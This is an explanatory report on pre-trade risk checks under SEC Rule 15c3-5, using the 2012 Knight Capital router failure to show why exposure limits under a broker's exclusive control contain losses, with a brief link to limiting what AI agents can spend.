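# Pre-trade risk checks and the Knight Capital loss as a model for limiting what AI agents can spend

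## How automated orders reach a market and where the money is at risk

A pre-trade check is an automated test that an order to buy or sell must pass before it reaches the market. The test may compare the order's size with a preset maximum, its price with the current market price, or the running total of a customer's orders with a ceiling. If the order fails, the software rejects it. Since 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, has required brokers to run such checks on orders for shares and other securities. In the best-known failure, on 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent out unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's penalty order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

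How much a check can prevent depends on where along an order's path it sits, and on which sum of money it measures.

### The path of an order

A trading website or phone app connects customers to a broker, not directly to a stock exchange as many assume, and the broker decides where each order goes. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes the process in its guide *How Online Stock Trading Works* (2024). The broker first reviews the order against the law and its own policies. It can then fill the order itself or send it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers but is not an exchange), or a wholesaler (a firm that often trades with customers out of its own inventory of shares).

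The order executes when it is matched with a seller on acceptable terms. The price is now fixed, and the customer receives a confirmation for $250. A clearing firm compares the two sides' records and has one business day to settle the trade by moving the shares to the buyer's broker and the money to the seller's account.

When a trade is a mistake, execution matters more than settlement because the buyer owes the money from the moment of the trade, even though it moves a day later. Exchanges have policies for adjusting or cancelling erroneous trades, but a firm cannot count on them doing so. The price may also change before an order arrives, and the SEC's investor leaflet *Trade Execution* (2013) warns that it could be "slightly – or very – different" from the one on the customer's screen.

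The customer in this example lacks market access, the ability to send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue. On US exchanges only members have it, and members must be registered brokers. A broker uses its market access to trade for itself and its customers, and sometimes lends it to a customer, such as a hedge fund, that wants to trade faster than the usual route allows. That customer's orders then carry the broker's identifier, the code a venue uses to recognise who is trading. The orders may pass through the broker's own systems (direct market access) or go straight to the venue (sponsored access). When it adopted the rule on pre-trade checks, the SEC (2010) stressed that the broker is legally responsible in both cases for everything that happens under its identifier. Some brokers had nonetheless been lending out their identifiers with no checks at all, a practice the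 rule ended.

### Parent orders and child orders

A large order rarely goes to market in one piece. A single venue may not have enough shares on offer at a good price, and a buyer who shows the whole order at once is likely to push the price up. Brokers therefore use a program called a router to split the order. The router receives the original order, known as the parent order, and sends out smaller child orders to fill it.

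Suppose a parent order is for 10,000 shares. The router finds 3,000 on offer at one exchange and 2,000 at another, and sends a child order to each. The first fills completely. The second fills only 500 shares because another buyer got there first, and the remaining 1,500 wait at the exchange. The customer has now bought 3,500 shares, has an open order for 1,500 more, and has 5,000 not yet sent to an exchange. An open order has reached a venue but has neither executed nor been cancelled. It can become a trade at any moment without further action from the sender, so it is already a kind of commitment.

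The router also has to keep a running count of the shares the parent order still requires. It must subtract the shares from each child order that executes, and stop sending child orders when the count reaches zero. If the count fails, nothing in the parent order limits how many child orders the router sends.

Even when everything works, trading algorithms turn each parent order into many child orders. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *Trading Algorithms*, examined the orders that 961 clients gave to one big provider of trading algorithms between 2012 and 2016. Some 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The clients wanted to trade $675 billion of shares, but the child orders added up to $2.1 trillion, presumably because algorithms often cancel an unfilled order and send it again at a new price. People could in principle review the parent orders, but there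 are far too many child orders to review by hand.

### Where a check can sit

Checks can be placed at every handover along this path. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from the futures industry's trade association, describes checks at the trader, the broker and the exchange. The same test, a maximum order size, serves a different purpose at each. In the trader's software, it keeps the trader within its own tolerance for risk. The broker uses it to hold a customer to the limits the broker set after reviewing that customer's risk. The exchange uses it to protect the market from an order too big for the buyers and sellers present.

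The check's position within the broker also matters. A check placed before the router tests parent orders. If the router then malfunctions and sends too many child orders, that check will already have approved a sound parent order, and only a check between the router and the exchange can stop the excess.

No check along an order's path covers every risk. An exchange can test every order it receives, but it cannot see what the same firm is doing on other exchanges. A broker can add up a customer's orders across exchanges, but not the orders the customer places through a second broker. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms, exchanges and clearinghouses. It reported that at times none of the parties to a trade had a complete picture of a firm's positions across markets,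 and that some trading firms could not calculate their own.

Checks also take time, and fast traders compete on speed. A broker with slow checks can lose customers to a quicker one, whereas an exchange's checks delay all its users equally. The Chicago Fed found brokers advertising how fast they could check an order, and warned that some might loosen their checks to speed them up. Other brokers ran no checks of their own and relied on the exchange's.

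### Notional value, exposure and loss

A trader who owns shares has a long position and gains if the price rises. A trader with a short position has sold shares she does not own, usually after borrowing them, and must buy them back later. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* uses the example of a share sold short at $60. The seller makes $20 if she buys it back at $40 and loses $20 if she buys it back at $80. Traders normally take short positions on purpose, but a faulty program also creates one if it sells shares the firm does not have.

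A position involves three different sums of money, and limiting one does not limit the others. For example, a firm might mistakenly buy 50,000 shares at $20 each.

The notional value of the position is its price multiplied by its quantity, here $1 million. Software can calculate this before the trade because the order includes the quantity, and the price can be taken from the order or, if it doesn't include one, from the current market.

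Exposure is the total that a firm or customer has committed through completed trades and open orders. If the program in the example also has open orders to buy another 10,000 shares at $20, the firm's exposure is $1.2 million, although it has bought only $1 million of shares so far. The FIA guidance recommends counting open orders this way so that a position stays within its limit even if they all fill.

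The loss is whatever the firm fails to get back. Suppose it notices the mistake, cancels the open orders and sells the 50,000 shares at $19. It receives $950,000 and has lost $50,000, or 5% of the notional value. Nobody could have computed that loss in advance, because it depends on how the price moved in the meantime and how far the firm's own selling pushed it down. Risk checks therefore limit notional value or exposure, which a program can measure in time, as a substitute for limiting the loss itself.

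The notional value of a long position is the most a firm can lose on it, because shares cannot fall below zero. A firm that pays $1 million for shares can lose at most $1 million. The loss on a short position has no upper limit, because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise. Suppose a firm mistakenly sells short 50,000 shares at $20 and receives $1 million. If the price rises to $21, the firm pays $1.05 million to buy them back and loses $50,000. At $40 it loses $1 million, and at $60 it loses $2 million, twice the notional value of the original sale.

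Long and short positions can be totaled as a net or a gross figure. A firm that is long $1 million in one company's shares and short $1 million in another's has a net position of zero and a gross position of $2 million. The net figure may be a fair measure of risk if the two shares move together, but if the first falls while the second rises, the firm loses on both. A malfunctioning program has not chosen its positions to offset one another, so the gross figure is a better measure of its risk.

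When a broker trades for itself, losses come out of its own capital. When it trades for a customer, the customer bears the loss, but the broker that clears the trade is financially responsible for it and must cover whatever the customer cannot pay. In effect, the broker has extended credit. The SEC rule therefore refers to credit thresholds for customers and capital thresholds for the broker's own trading. Both are preset limits on exposure. The broker bases credit thresholds on the customer's business and finances, and capital thresholds on its own resources.

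### Before the trade or after it

The alternative to a pre-trade check is post-trade monitoring, watching trades or positions after execution. It can reveal an error but cannot stop the first loss. However, it does not slow orders down, and it uses data from actual trades, including the prices the firm got. Exchanges support it by sending "drop copies", reports of completed trades, to the trading firm and its clearing broker. In 2012, according to the Chicago Fed, some exchanges sent these within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day.

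When people handled every order, the distinction between checking and monitoring hardly mattered. Until roughly the early 2000s, people bought and sold most exchange-traded instruments in the United States by telephone and on paper. One person took down an order and another passed it on. Both knew roughly where the market was trading and could question a figure that looked wrong. Mistakes still got through, but only one at a time.

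A program can repeat a mistake much faster than a person can. In an example from the SEC's 2010 release, a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000 per order. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the algorithm enters 120,000 orders with a notional value of $720 million. A clerk making the same error by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have entered $72,000 worth in the same time.

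The total here is the number of orders per second, times the value of each, times the number of seconds until somebody stops it. Post-trade monitoring can reduce only the last of these. Better screens and faster drop copies might cut that time from two minutes to ten seconds, but the firm would still send $60 million of orders. A pre-trade check on exposure works however long the staff take to notice. With a ceiling of $10 million, the check would reject order number 1,667, less than two seconds after the malfunction began, and would keep rejecting orders after that. If the firm then closed its position at prices 5% worse, it would lose about $500,000. Without the ceiling, the same 5% would come to $36 million if all the orders sent in two minutes had executed. In its order against Knight, the SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme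 event".

A pre-trade check would have had to keep a running total across orders to catch the error, which was in the total. An order for $6,000 of shares is unremarkable, so a test of each order's size or price would have let all 120,000 through.

The choice between checking beforehand and monitoring afterwards arises wherever software can commit money on its own, not only in share trading. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, here including payments and trades, without a person approving each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of Manus AI, an agent that can make purchases online. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) expect that such systems could replace people in deciding to start a payment. An owner who finds out what an agent bought by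 reading the next month's card statement is relying on post-trade monitoring.

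## The Knight Capital failure of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was one of the biggest brokers in the US stock market, accounting for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares throughout 2011 and 2012. Its largest business was market making, which means offering to buy shares from other investors and sell shares to them, using the firm's own money. Many of the orders came from customers of online brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E\*Trade (Popper, 2012, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*).

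The router that failed, called SMARS, handled at least 1% of US share trading. The SEC's October 2013 penalty order is the most detailed account of the failure. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings.

### The old code in the router

SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never removed. While in use, Power Peg had the counter a router needs to stop once a parent order is filled.

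In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS program to use it for another purpose. This left Power Peg without a working counter, so it would have sent child orders indefinitely if activated. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so nobody found the fault. It did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the code.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new program for orders from individual investors, on 1 August 2012. The SEC approved it on 3 July. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that tells the router which code to run. A "yes" would send the order to the NYSE program if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server had the old code.

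The change was therefore safe only if every server had the new code. SMARS ran on eight servers, and from 27 July Knight updated a few at a time over several days. A technician failed to update the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but SMARS had none.

### From the first e-mail to the last order

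The first sign of trouble came before the market opened at 9:30. At about 8:01, when SMARS processed some customers' orders for the early trading session, another Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 a group of Knight employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the employees generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault, although they named the code responsible.

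When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. That server kept sending child orders for each parent order it received, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not send that information to SMARS.

Over about 45 minutes, 212 small orders from individual investors led to more than 4 million executions, in which Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades for each parent order, or nearly 1,500 a second. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a typical one would not have looked unusual. (The SEC (2013) wrote of "more than 4 million orders" in its press release, but the figure in the penalty order is for executions. The number of orders sent was also in the millions.)

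The router left Knight with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The difference was only about $350 million, but Knight had to close every position, and together they came to about $6.65 billion. That was more than four times the firm's equity (its assets minus its debts), which was $1.5 billion at the end of June according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012).

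Knight's orders were large enough to move prices against it. The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

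The effects on the market lasted longer than the malfunction. Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that stocks in which Knight built large long positions rose by about 4% during the episode, while those it sold short heavily fell by about 4%. Prices took a day to return to normal, but for over a week large investors such as funds paid more than usual to trade.

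The NYSE contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, the exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*, a press report from that week. Trading volume kept growing until 9:58, when it reached six times its usual level, and was close to normal again by 10:15.

Knight could have stopped the orders by disconnecting SMARS from the market without first understanding the fault. But it had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still trading.

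In one attempted repair, Knight made matters worse by uninstalling the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first step when a system fails just after an update, but here the new code had kept orders away from Power Peg. Without it, incoming orders, which still carried the flag, started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC did not say when this happened, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the missed server and how much from the repair.

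### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

Knight had automated checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system, and the system that filled customer orders inside the firm. These checks all ran before orders reached SMARS, and they correctly passed the 212 parent orders, which were genuine and small. Knight had almost no checks between SMARS and the exchanges. The SEC's example of a suitable control was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This comparison could have detected that a few hundred small orders had become millions, without any information about Power Peg or market prices.

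One control did apply to child orders. It prevented their limit price, the worst price at which an order may execute, from being more than 9.5% above the best offer for a purchase or 9.5% below the best bid for a sale. Both limits were based on prices when SMARS received the parent order. If the best offer was $20, the router could pay up to $21.90. But the control did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212.

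The cap would probably have done little even if it had covered them. It restricted the price of each order but not the quantity, so the router could have kept buying as long as the price stayed in range. In most of the stocks, the price apparently did stay in range. Only 37 of the 154 moved by more than 10% with Knight doing most of the trading, and the average move that Bogousslavsky and colleagues measured was well under half the cap.

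Limits on total positions would have been better suited to the problem. Some of Knight's trading groups had such limits, but they left out open orders. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Once a parent order was full, every further trade on it was unmatched. The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, and the firm's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that. But no software blocked further orders when the account exceeded its limit. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that could block orders, although the market access rule required one.

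The account also held positions from several other sources, so employees could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

At the opening, senior employees saw the positions growing in PMON, Knight's main tool for post-trade monitoring. PMON could not stop an order and sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not show limits either, so anyone looking at the 33 Account had to remember that its limit was $2 million. When trading was heavy, as it was on 1 August, PMON ran late and its figures were inaccurate.

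Knight was capable of building an automatic stop. The SEC mentioned in a footnote that certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when their losses passed a set limit. SMARS had no similar stop, and the firm's reviews of its controls help explain why. Before the market access rule took effect in July 2011, the compliance department listed Knight's existing controls, confirmed that each worked as intended, and concluded that the firm met the rule. The review did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

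Later reviews had the same gap. They also started from an incomplete and partly wrong written description of the controls, and employees spent much of their time correcting it. The description left out one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had already had several erroneous trades. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting mistake he did not notice, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

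### How large the loss was

Sources give two figures for the loss because Knight published an estimate first and a final figure later. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had traded out of the whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million", the number most early reports use. That autumn, Knight Capital Group's third-quarter results, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, gave a trading loss of $457.6 million and $3.5 million in professional fees, for a total of $461.1 million. The results did not explain why the trading loss was higher than first announced.

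The audited *Statement of Financial Condition* of Knight Capital Americas, Knight's brokerage subsidiary, also gives $457.6 million, the best figure for the trading loss alone. The SEC's "more than $460 million" is consistent with the total including fees, although the SEC described all of it as a loss on the positions. The $389.9 million in the headline of the results is Knight's net loss for the whole quarter, after a tax benefit and a large write-down of other assets.

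According to Popper, Knight lost most of the money when it closed its positions. The router's buying had pushed prices up, and Knight then had to sell those shares for less. Its short selling had pushed other prices down, and it had to buy those shares back for more. The trading loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions. Prices moved by only 4% on average, and the loss was perhaps larger because Knight had to close such large positions quickly.

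There is little information about the sale. *All Eyes on Knight Capital Group Inc* (2012), a blog post, relayed a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. According to the report, Knight did not want to sell on the open market, so it waited until trading ended at 4 p.m. to look for a single buyer. Goldman Sachs then reportedly bought everything in one block and charged Knight $440 million for the transaction. This second-hand account is consistent with Knight's announcement the next day that it had got rid of the whole position.

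Knight could not simply have the trades undone. The NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and funds and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, an industry magazine. Rules that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010 let exchanges cancel a trade only if its price was far enough from a reference price. For a stock at $25 or less, its price had to be at least 10% away from the price that triggered a trading pause.

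Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the decision not to go beyond these rules. In an interview in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she argued that there was no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market: "They needed to be able to bear those costs themselves." Cancelling more trades would have taken profits from investors who had dealt with Knight in good faith and given other brokers less reason to pay for better controls.

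### Rescue, merger and penalty

The loss exceeded both the $365 million in cash that Knight had held at the end of June and its revenue for the second quarter. Its share price fell 32% on Wednesday, the day of the failure, and another 63% on Thursday, losing three quarters of its value in total. The Chicago Fed reported that three of its big customers, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, temporarily stopped sending Knight orders. Knight announced on Thursday that its brokerage subsidiaries still met the regulators' minimum for liquid capital, but the SEC's later order refers to "significant net capital problems" resulting from the failure.

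Six financial firms rescued Knight over the weekend. On Monday 6 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had raised $400 million from the investment bank Jefferies, which had arranged the deal, and from Blackstone, Getco, Stephens, Stifel Financial and TD Ameritrade. The investors received preferred shares paying a 2% dividend, which they could exchange for ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Knight's ordinary shares had closed at $2.58 on Thursday 2 August.

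At $1.50 a share, $400 million converts into about 267 million new shares. Knight previously had only about 98 million ordinary shares, so the new investors could end up with 73% of the company, which matches the figure in Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. Knight stayed in business, but its existing shareholders bore the loss by giving up most of their ownership.

In December 2012, Getco, a rival market maker and one of Knight's six rescuers, agreed to take over Knight in a deal worth roughly $1.4 billion, according to FX Markets' *Knight Capital and Getco merger to close in Q2*. The two firms combined on 1 July 2013 as KCG Holdings.

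On 16 October 2013 the SEC penalised Knight, which agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules. The router had sold large numbers of shares that Knight did not own, and Knight had not marked these orders as short sales or made sure it could borrow the shares.

The SEC's case against Knight was its first under the market access rule, but exchanges had already enforced the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* lists two earlier cases. One was Nasdaq's December 2011 case against Jefferies, the firm that later arranged Knight's rescue.

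The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss. Brokers deciding how much to spend on controls were surely more alarmed by what happened to Knight's shareholders. Schapiro told the industry that the misuse of technology "can be a life-threatening experience" for a firm.

### Preventing the failure and containing it

A software fault made Knight's SMARS system send orders that nobody wanted. Knight had no working limits to stop them, so they continued until people found the fault. The SEC discussed remedies for both problems.

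It thought that better handling of the software could have prevented the event. A second technician, following a written procedure, could have noticed that one server lacked the new code. Staff could have fixed the problem before 9:30 if Knight's monitoring had included the 97 e-mails. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that it no longer had a working counter. Each of these measures would have taken little effort, and any one might have been enough.

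A capital threshold connected to Knight's order entry would have contained the loss without preventing the error. Power Peg would still have started on the eighth server, and Knight would still have bought and sold shares by mistake, but SMARS would have stopped sending orders when the threshold was reached, whether or not anyone understood why. The SEC concluded that the lack of such a link contributed to Knight's failure to recognise quickly how serious the problem was and to limit the damage while staff worked on the software. It wrote that the mistakes with the code were "made more consequential" by the lack of adequate controls in SMARS.

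The Chicago Fed had reached a similar view in October 2012, a year before the SEC's order. It listed four controls that might have helped contain the loss: a cap on the number of orders sent in a given time, a kill switch, a limit on positions during the day, and a limit on losses.

A check on installing new code can prevent only failures that come from installing new code, and fixing one fault can introduce another. One firm told the Chicago Fed that it had twice lost control of a trading algorithm, the second time because someone had introduced a bug while fixing the first problem. A limit on orders or positions works even if nobody predicted the fault, though it doesn't prevent losses that occur before it takes effect.

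Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it used test data one weekend to rehearse disaster recovery. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data by mistake, and the desk's system offered to buy and sell shares at prices based on that data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting prices after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to the recovery checklist. These changes made the same accident less likely, but Knight did not examine whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from its other systems. One of those systems, SMARS, failed ten months later for an unrelated reason.

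## What the market access rule requires and who controls the checks

The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010 and adopted it as Rule 15c3-5 on 3 November 2010, 21 months before Knight's SMARS system malfunctioned. Brokers had to comply with most of it from 14 July 2011.

The SEC postponed the requirement for credit and capital thresholds to 30 November 2011, along with all checks on bonds and other fixed-income securities (Federal Register, 2011). Three industry groups had asked for the delay, telling the SEC that many brokers did not yet have thresholds of the required kind and that building them could be complicated. The firm-wide capital threshold that Knight lacked was one of these, and by August 2012 it had been compulsory for eight months.

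### Unfiltered access and the crash of May 2010

The SEC was most worried about sponsored access, where orders bypass the broker's own systems. Traders called it "unfiltered" or "naked" access if nobody ran pre-trade checks. When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote that a broker in this position might not know what trading was happening under its identifier and had no way to control it. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had suitable checks.

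A broker that cannot cover a customer's losses may fail, which would also put its other customers and the firms it trades with at risk. Exchanges and FINRA already had rules and guidance on lending market access, but the SEC wanted a single standard across all venues so that brokers could not choose the venue with the most lenient rules.

On 6 May 2010, while the SEC was considering the proposal, US share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC cited the crash to show how fast prices could move across many securities at once, though it did not blame the crash on unfiltered access. It reasoned that a shock from a computer fault or a typing mistake could spread in the same way. The crash made the case for the rule more urgent, but the final version differed little from the SEC's original proposal.

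Some commenters wanted the SEC to regulate only unfiltered access, since ordinary brokerage seemed less risky. The SEC refused because a program can malfunction or a trader can exceed a limit whether the broker is trading for itself, handling a customer's order in the traditional way, or letting a customer trade under its identifier. A rule limited to unfiltered access would not have covered SMARS, Knight's own router.

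The SEC expected the rule to change little at firms like Knight. It thought existing controls might "substantially" satisfy the rule for traditional brokerage and for brokers' own trading. It estimated that a broker with two connections to each of two venues would pay an outside supplier $96,000 a year for the checks. One commenter expected suppliers to charge more than $1 million a year, and another expected more than $2 million. The SEC replied that its estimates were averages and that most brokers were already close to full compliance.

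That looks optimistic, given that the industry asked for a delay a few months later. Knight's own compliance review was just as optimistic.

### The rule's main requirements

The rule applies to any broker with market access, which the SEC estimates is about 1,375 firms. About 80 of them operate alternative trading systems, and they must run the checks themselves when they let non-broker customers trade directly. An order may pass through several brokers, but only the one whose market access it uses has to comply. The SEC did not want every firm in the chain to repeat the same checks.

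Paragraph (b) gives the broker a general duty to establish, document and maintain a system of controls and supervisory procedures for managing the risks of market access. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls, which examiners can ask to see.

Paragraph (c) lists what the system must include, starting with two financial checks. The first must reject orders that would take a customer over its credit threshold or the broker over its capital threshold. The second must reject orders that appear erroneous because their price or size is out of range or they look like duplicates.

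The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value would not catch the mistake, but a comparison with the market price would. The broker can apply the price check to single orders or to orders "over a short period of time". Checking over a period is better suited to catching a malfunctioning program whose individual orders all look normal.

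The same paragraph requires four regulatory controls:

- The broker must block an order that does not yet meet a legal condition for entering it. For instance, the broker has to mark short sales as such, and must not send orders that violate a trading halt.
- It must block orders for securities that it or the customer may not trade.
- It must restrict its trading systems to people and accounts it has approved.
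- Its surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

The last of these is post-trade monitoring, which the SEC called a "valuable supplement" to the pre-trade checks because completed trades give a more definite measure of exposure. Staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately but can take longer to search them for fraud and manipulation.

The most distinctive part of the market access rule is paragraph (d), which covers who controls the checks. Paragraph (e) requires the broker to follow a written procedure to review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year, and to fix any problems promptly. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Commenters suggested letting a risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm sign instead. The SEC insisted that the chief executive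 sign, partly to make the business and compliance sides of a firm talk to each other. But chief executives usually rely on the review when they sign, and Knight's review was inadequate.

### What "reasonably designed" means

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to achieve their purpose, but it sets no numerical limits. For example, it does not specify a maximum order size or how large a capital threshold may be relative to the broker's capital. A broker that serves only individual investors can therefore have quite different checks from one that serves high-frequency traders. The SEC described its list of controls as a baseline that some firms would need to exceed.

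Under this standard, the SEC judges a broker's controls as well as the outcome. A broker with poor controls violates the rule even if nothing has gone wrong yet, but one bad order reaching the market does not by itself prove a violation, because even a sensible check can miss something.

In April 2014, six months after the order against Knight, the SEC's staff answered 19 questions about the rule in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). The answers represent the staff's views and are not binding rules.

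The staff's answers require a broker to "prevent the entry" of an order by stopping it before it leaves the broker's system. The staff rejected "chase and cancel", in which the broker sends an order that exceeds a limit and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order might execute before the cancellation arrives. They also rejected scrambling a bad order so that the venue cannot process it, because this could cause operational trouble for the venue.

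The staff also said that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system is used to execute the order. A person may do the checks only when the whole process is manual, for example when a broker on an exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it by hand. Market makers' quotes count as orders too, so a broker must guard against a system that floods the market with unintended offers to buy and sell.

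The amount of a threshold, by contrast, is a matter of "reasonable business judgment". The broker should be ready to show why it chose a figure, how it meaningfully limits the broker's exposure, and how the broker checks that it is still appropriate. A $10 billion threshold for a small hedge fund would not meet this standard, because the fund could ruin itself and the broker long before reaching it.

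Such a flexible standard makes it hard for a broker to know in advance whether its controls are good enough. In 2010, one commenter worried that the SEC might penalise a broker for not adding narrower thresholds for particular securities or industries, which the rule requires "where appropriate". Others pointed out that identical orders are sometimes deliberate, so a strict check for duplicates would block orders that customers wanted. The SEC answered that brokers should consider the type of customer and its past trading, but it did not say how many identical orders in how many seconds would be suspicious.

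A fixed number would have been easier to follow and enforce, but it would probably have been too tight for the largest brokers or too loose for the smallest. Because the rule sets no number, brokers learn much of what the standard requires from enforcement cases, after a broker's controls have failed.

### Why customers cannot run their own limits

Paragraph (d) puts the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to watch the checks in real time, and only that staff may adjust them. The SEC wrote this provision to stop brokers from leaving the checks to the customer or an outside supplier.

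A customer has a reason to prefer loose limits, because it keeps the profit if a large trade goes well, but the broker must cover any loss that the customer cannot. A customer that ran the required checks would be "policing itself", in the SEC's words.

Customers can still set stricter limits of their own, but they cannot loosen the broker's. Suppose a broker sets a hedge fund's credit threshold at $10 million, and the fund programs its own software to stop at $4 million. If a bug disables the fund's limit, or a trader switches it off, the broker's check still rejects orders that would exceed the $10 million threshold.

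One commenter objected that a customer's technology could work just as well as an independent developer's, and warned that if the broker's checks slowed customers' orders, the broker's own traders might gain an advantage over them. Another thought the delays "could destroy the business model" of certain arrangements for options traders. A third proposed letting a broker buy a risk system from its customer and disable the customer's access to it.

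The SEC barred brokers from relying on technology that a customer or its affiliate had designed, built or maintained, even though it acknowledged that some customers had sophisticated and effective systems. Software that a customer wrote might contain weaknesses that only the customer knows about, even if the customer cannot access it.

### When a broker can use outside software

A broker can write the checks itself or buy them from a software company, another broker or an exchange, provided the supplier is independent of the customer. The software can run on the supplier's premises, and the supplier can maintain and upgrade it. But the broker must be able to monitor the checks directly, and the supplier may change a limit only when the broker specifically tells it to.

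Independence depends on the actual relationship between the supplier and the customer. A supplier with no ownership ties to a hedge fund would still not be independent if it relied on the fund for much of its business and that reliance could interfere with its work for the broker. A broker cannot simply accept the two companies' assurances that they are independent. According to the SEC's staff, it might look into their ownership and business ties, follow up anything suspicious, and ask each to certify that it is independent of the other.

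A broker also may not assume that the software works just because an exchange supplies it. The SEC required brokers to investigate for themselves, rejecting a commenter's argument that they should be able to trust an exchange's description of its own tools unless they learned of a problem. A broker that uses separate tools at several exchanges must also coordinate them, because each tool monitors only part of a customer's trading.

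The staff were more cautious about placing the checks on a customer's premises. They did not forbid it, but the broker would need to rigorously assess the installation's security and keep monitoring it. Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to alter its software, regardless of who controls it under the contract.

### Who can change a limit during the day

A limit offers little protection if the person it restrains can raise it. Under the rule, only the broker that provides market access may change a limit during the trading day. The customer and other brokerages in the same corporate group may not.

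A broker may raise a threshold after it has blocked orders, for example because a customer has a good reason to trade more than usual. Under the staff's conditions, the broker has to consider whether the increase is appropriate in the circumstances, follow its supervisory procedures, and keep a record of its reasons.

In the meantime the check continues to reject orders. When a threshold works as intended, trading stops and resumes only if somebody with the authority to raise the threshold allows it. At Knight, by contrast, trading continued until somebody decided to stop it.

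A broker under pressure from a valuable customer might raise the threshold every time the customer reaches it. The software cannot check whether each increase was carefully considered or routine. A written record at least allows a reviewer or an SEC examiner to notice the pattern later.

### Why the broker answers for every order

When a hedge fund trades through a broker's market access, the rule applies to the broker, not the fund. The broker remains responsible even if the fund wrote the program, chose the trades and made the mistake.

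The SEC's main reason was that the broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order. The NYSE explained a second, practical reason in its comments on the proposal. An exchange has to be able to hold a particular firm responsible for each order. If responsibility depended on whose order it was, the exchange would first have to find out who that was and whether they were a regulated broker.

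Under this arrangement, the broker is liable for its customers' mistakes and can block their orders to limit that liability. If it could not block orders, it would have to rely on its customers' promises, as some brokers did before 2010.

The SEC allowed one exception, for cases in which another broker knows more about the customer. Suppose a small broker combines the orders of hundreds of clients in one account and trades through a larger broker's market access. The larger broker sees only the combined trading, so it cannot tell whether one client is selling shares to himself to create a false impression of activity. It can assign certain regulatory controls, such as surveillance for manipulation, to the smaller broker in a written contract. The larger broker must first investigate whether the smaller one can do the job, then review its performance regularly, and it remains responsible for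 the result.

The exception does not cover the financial checks, so the firm providing market access must apply the credit threshold itself, even when the customer is a registered broker.

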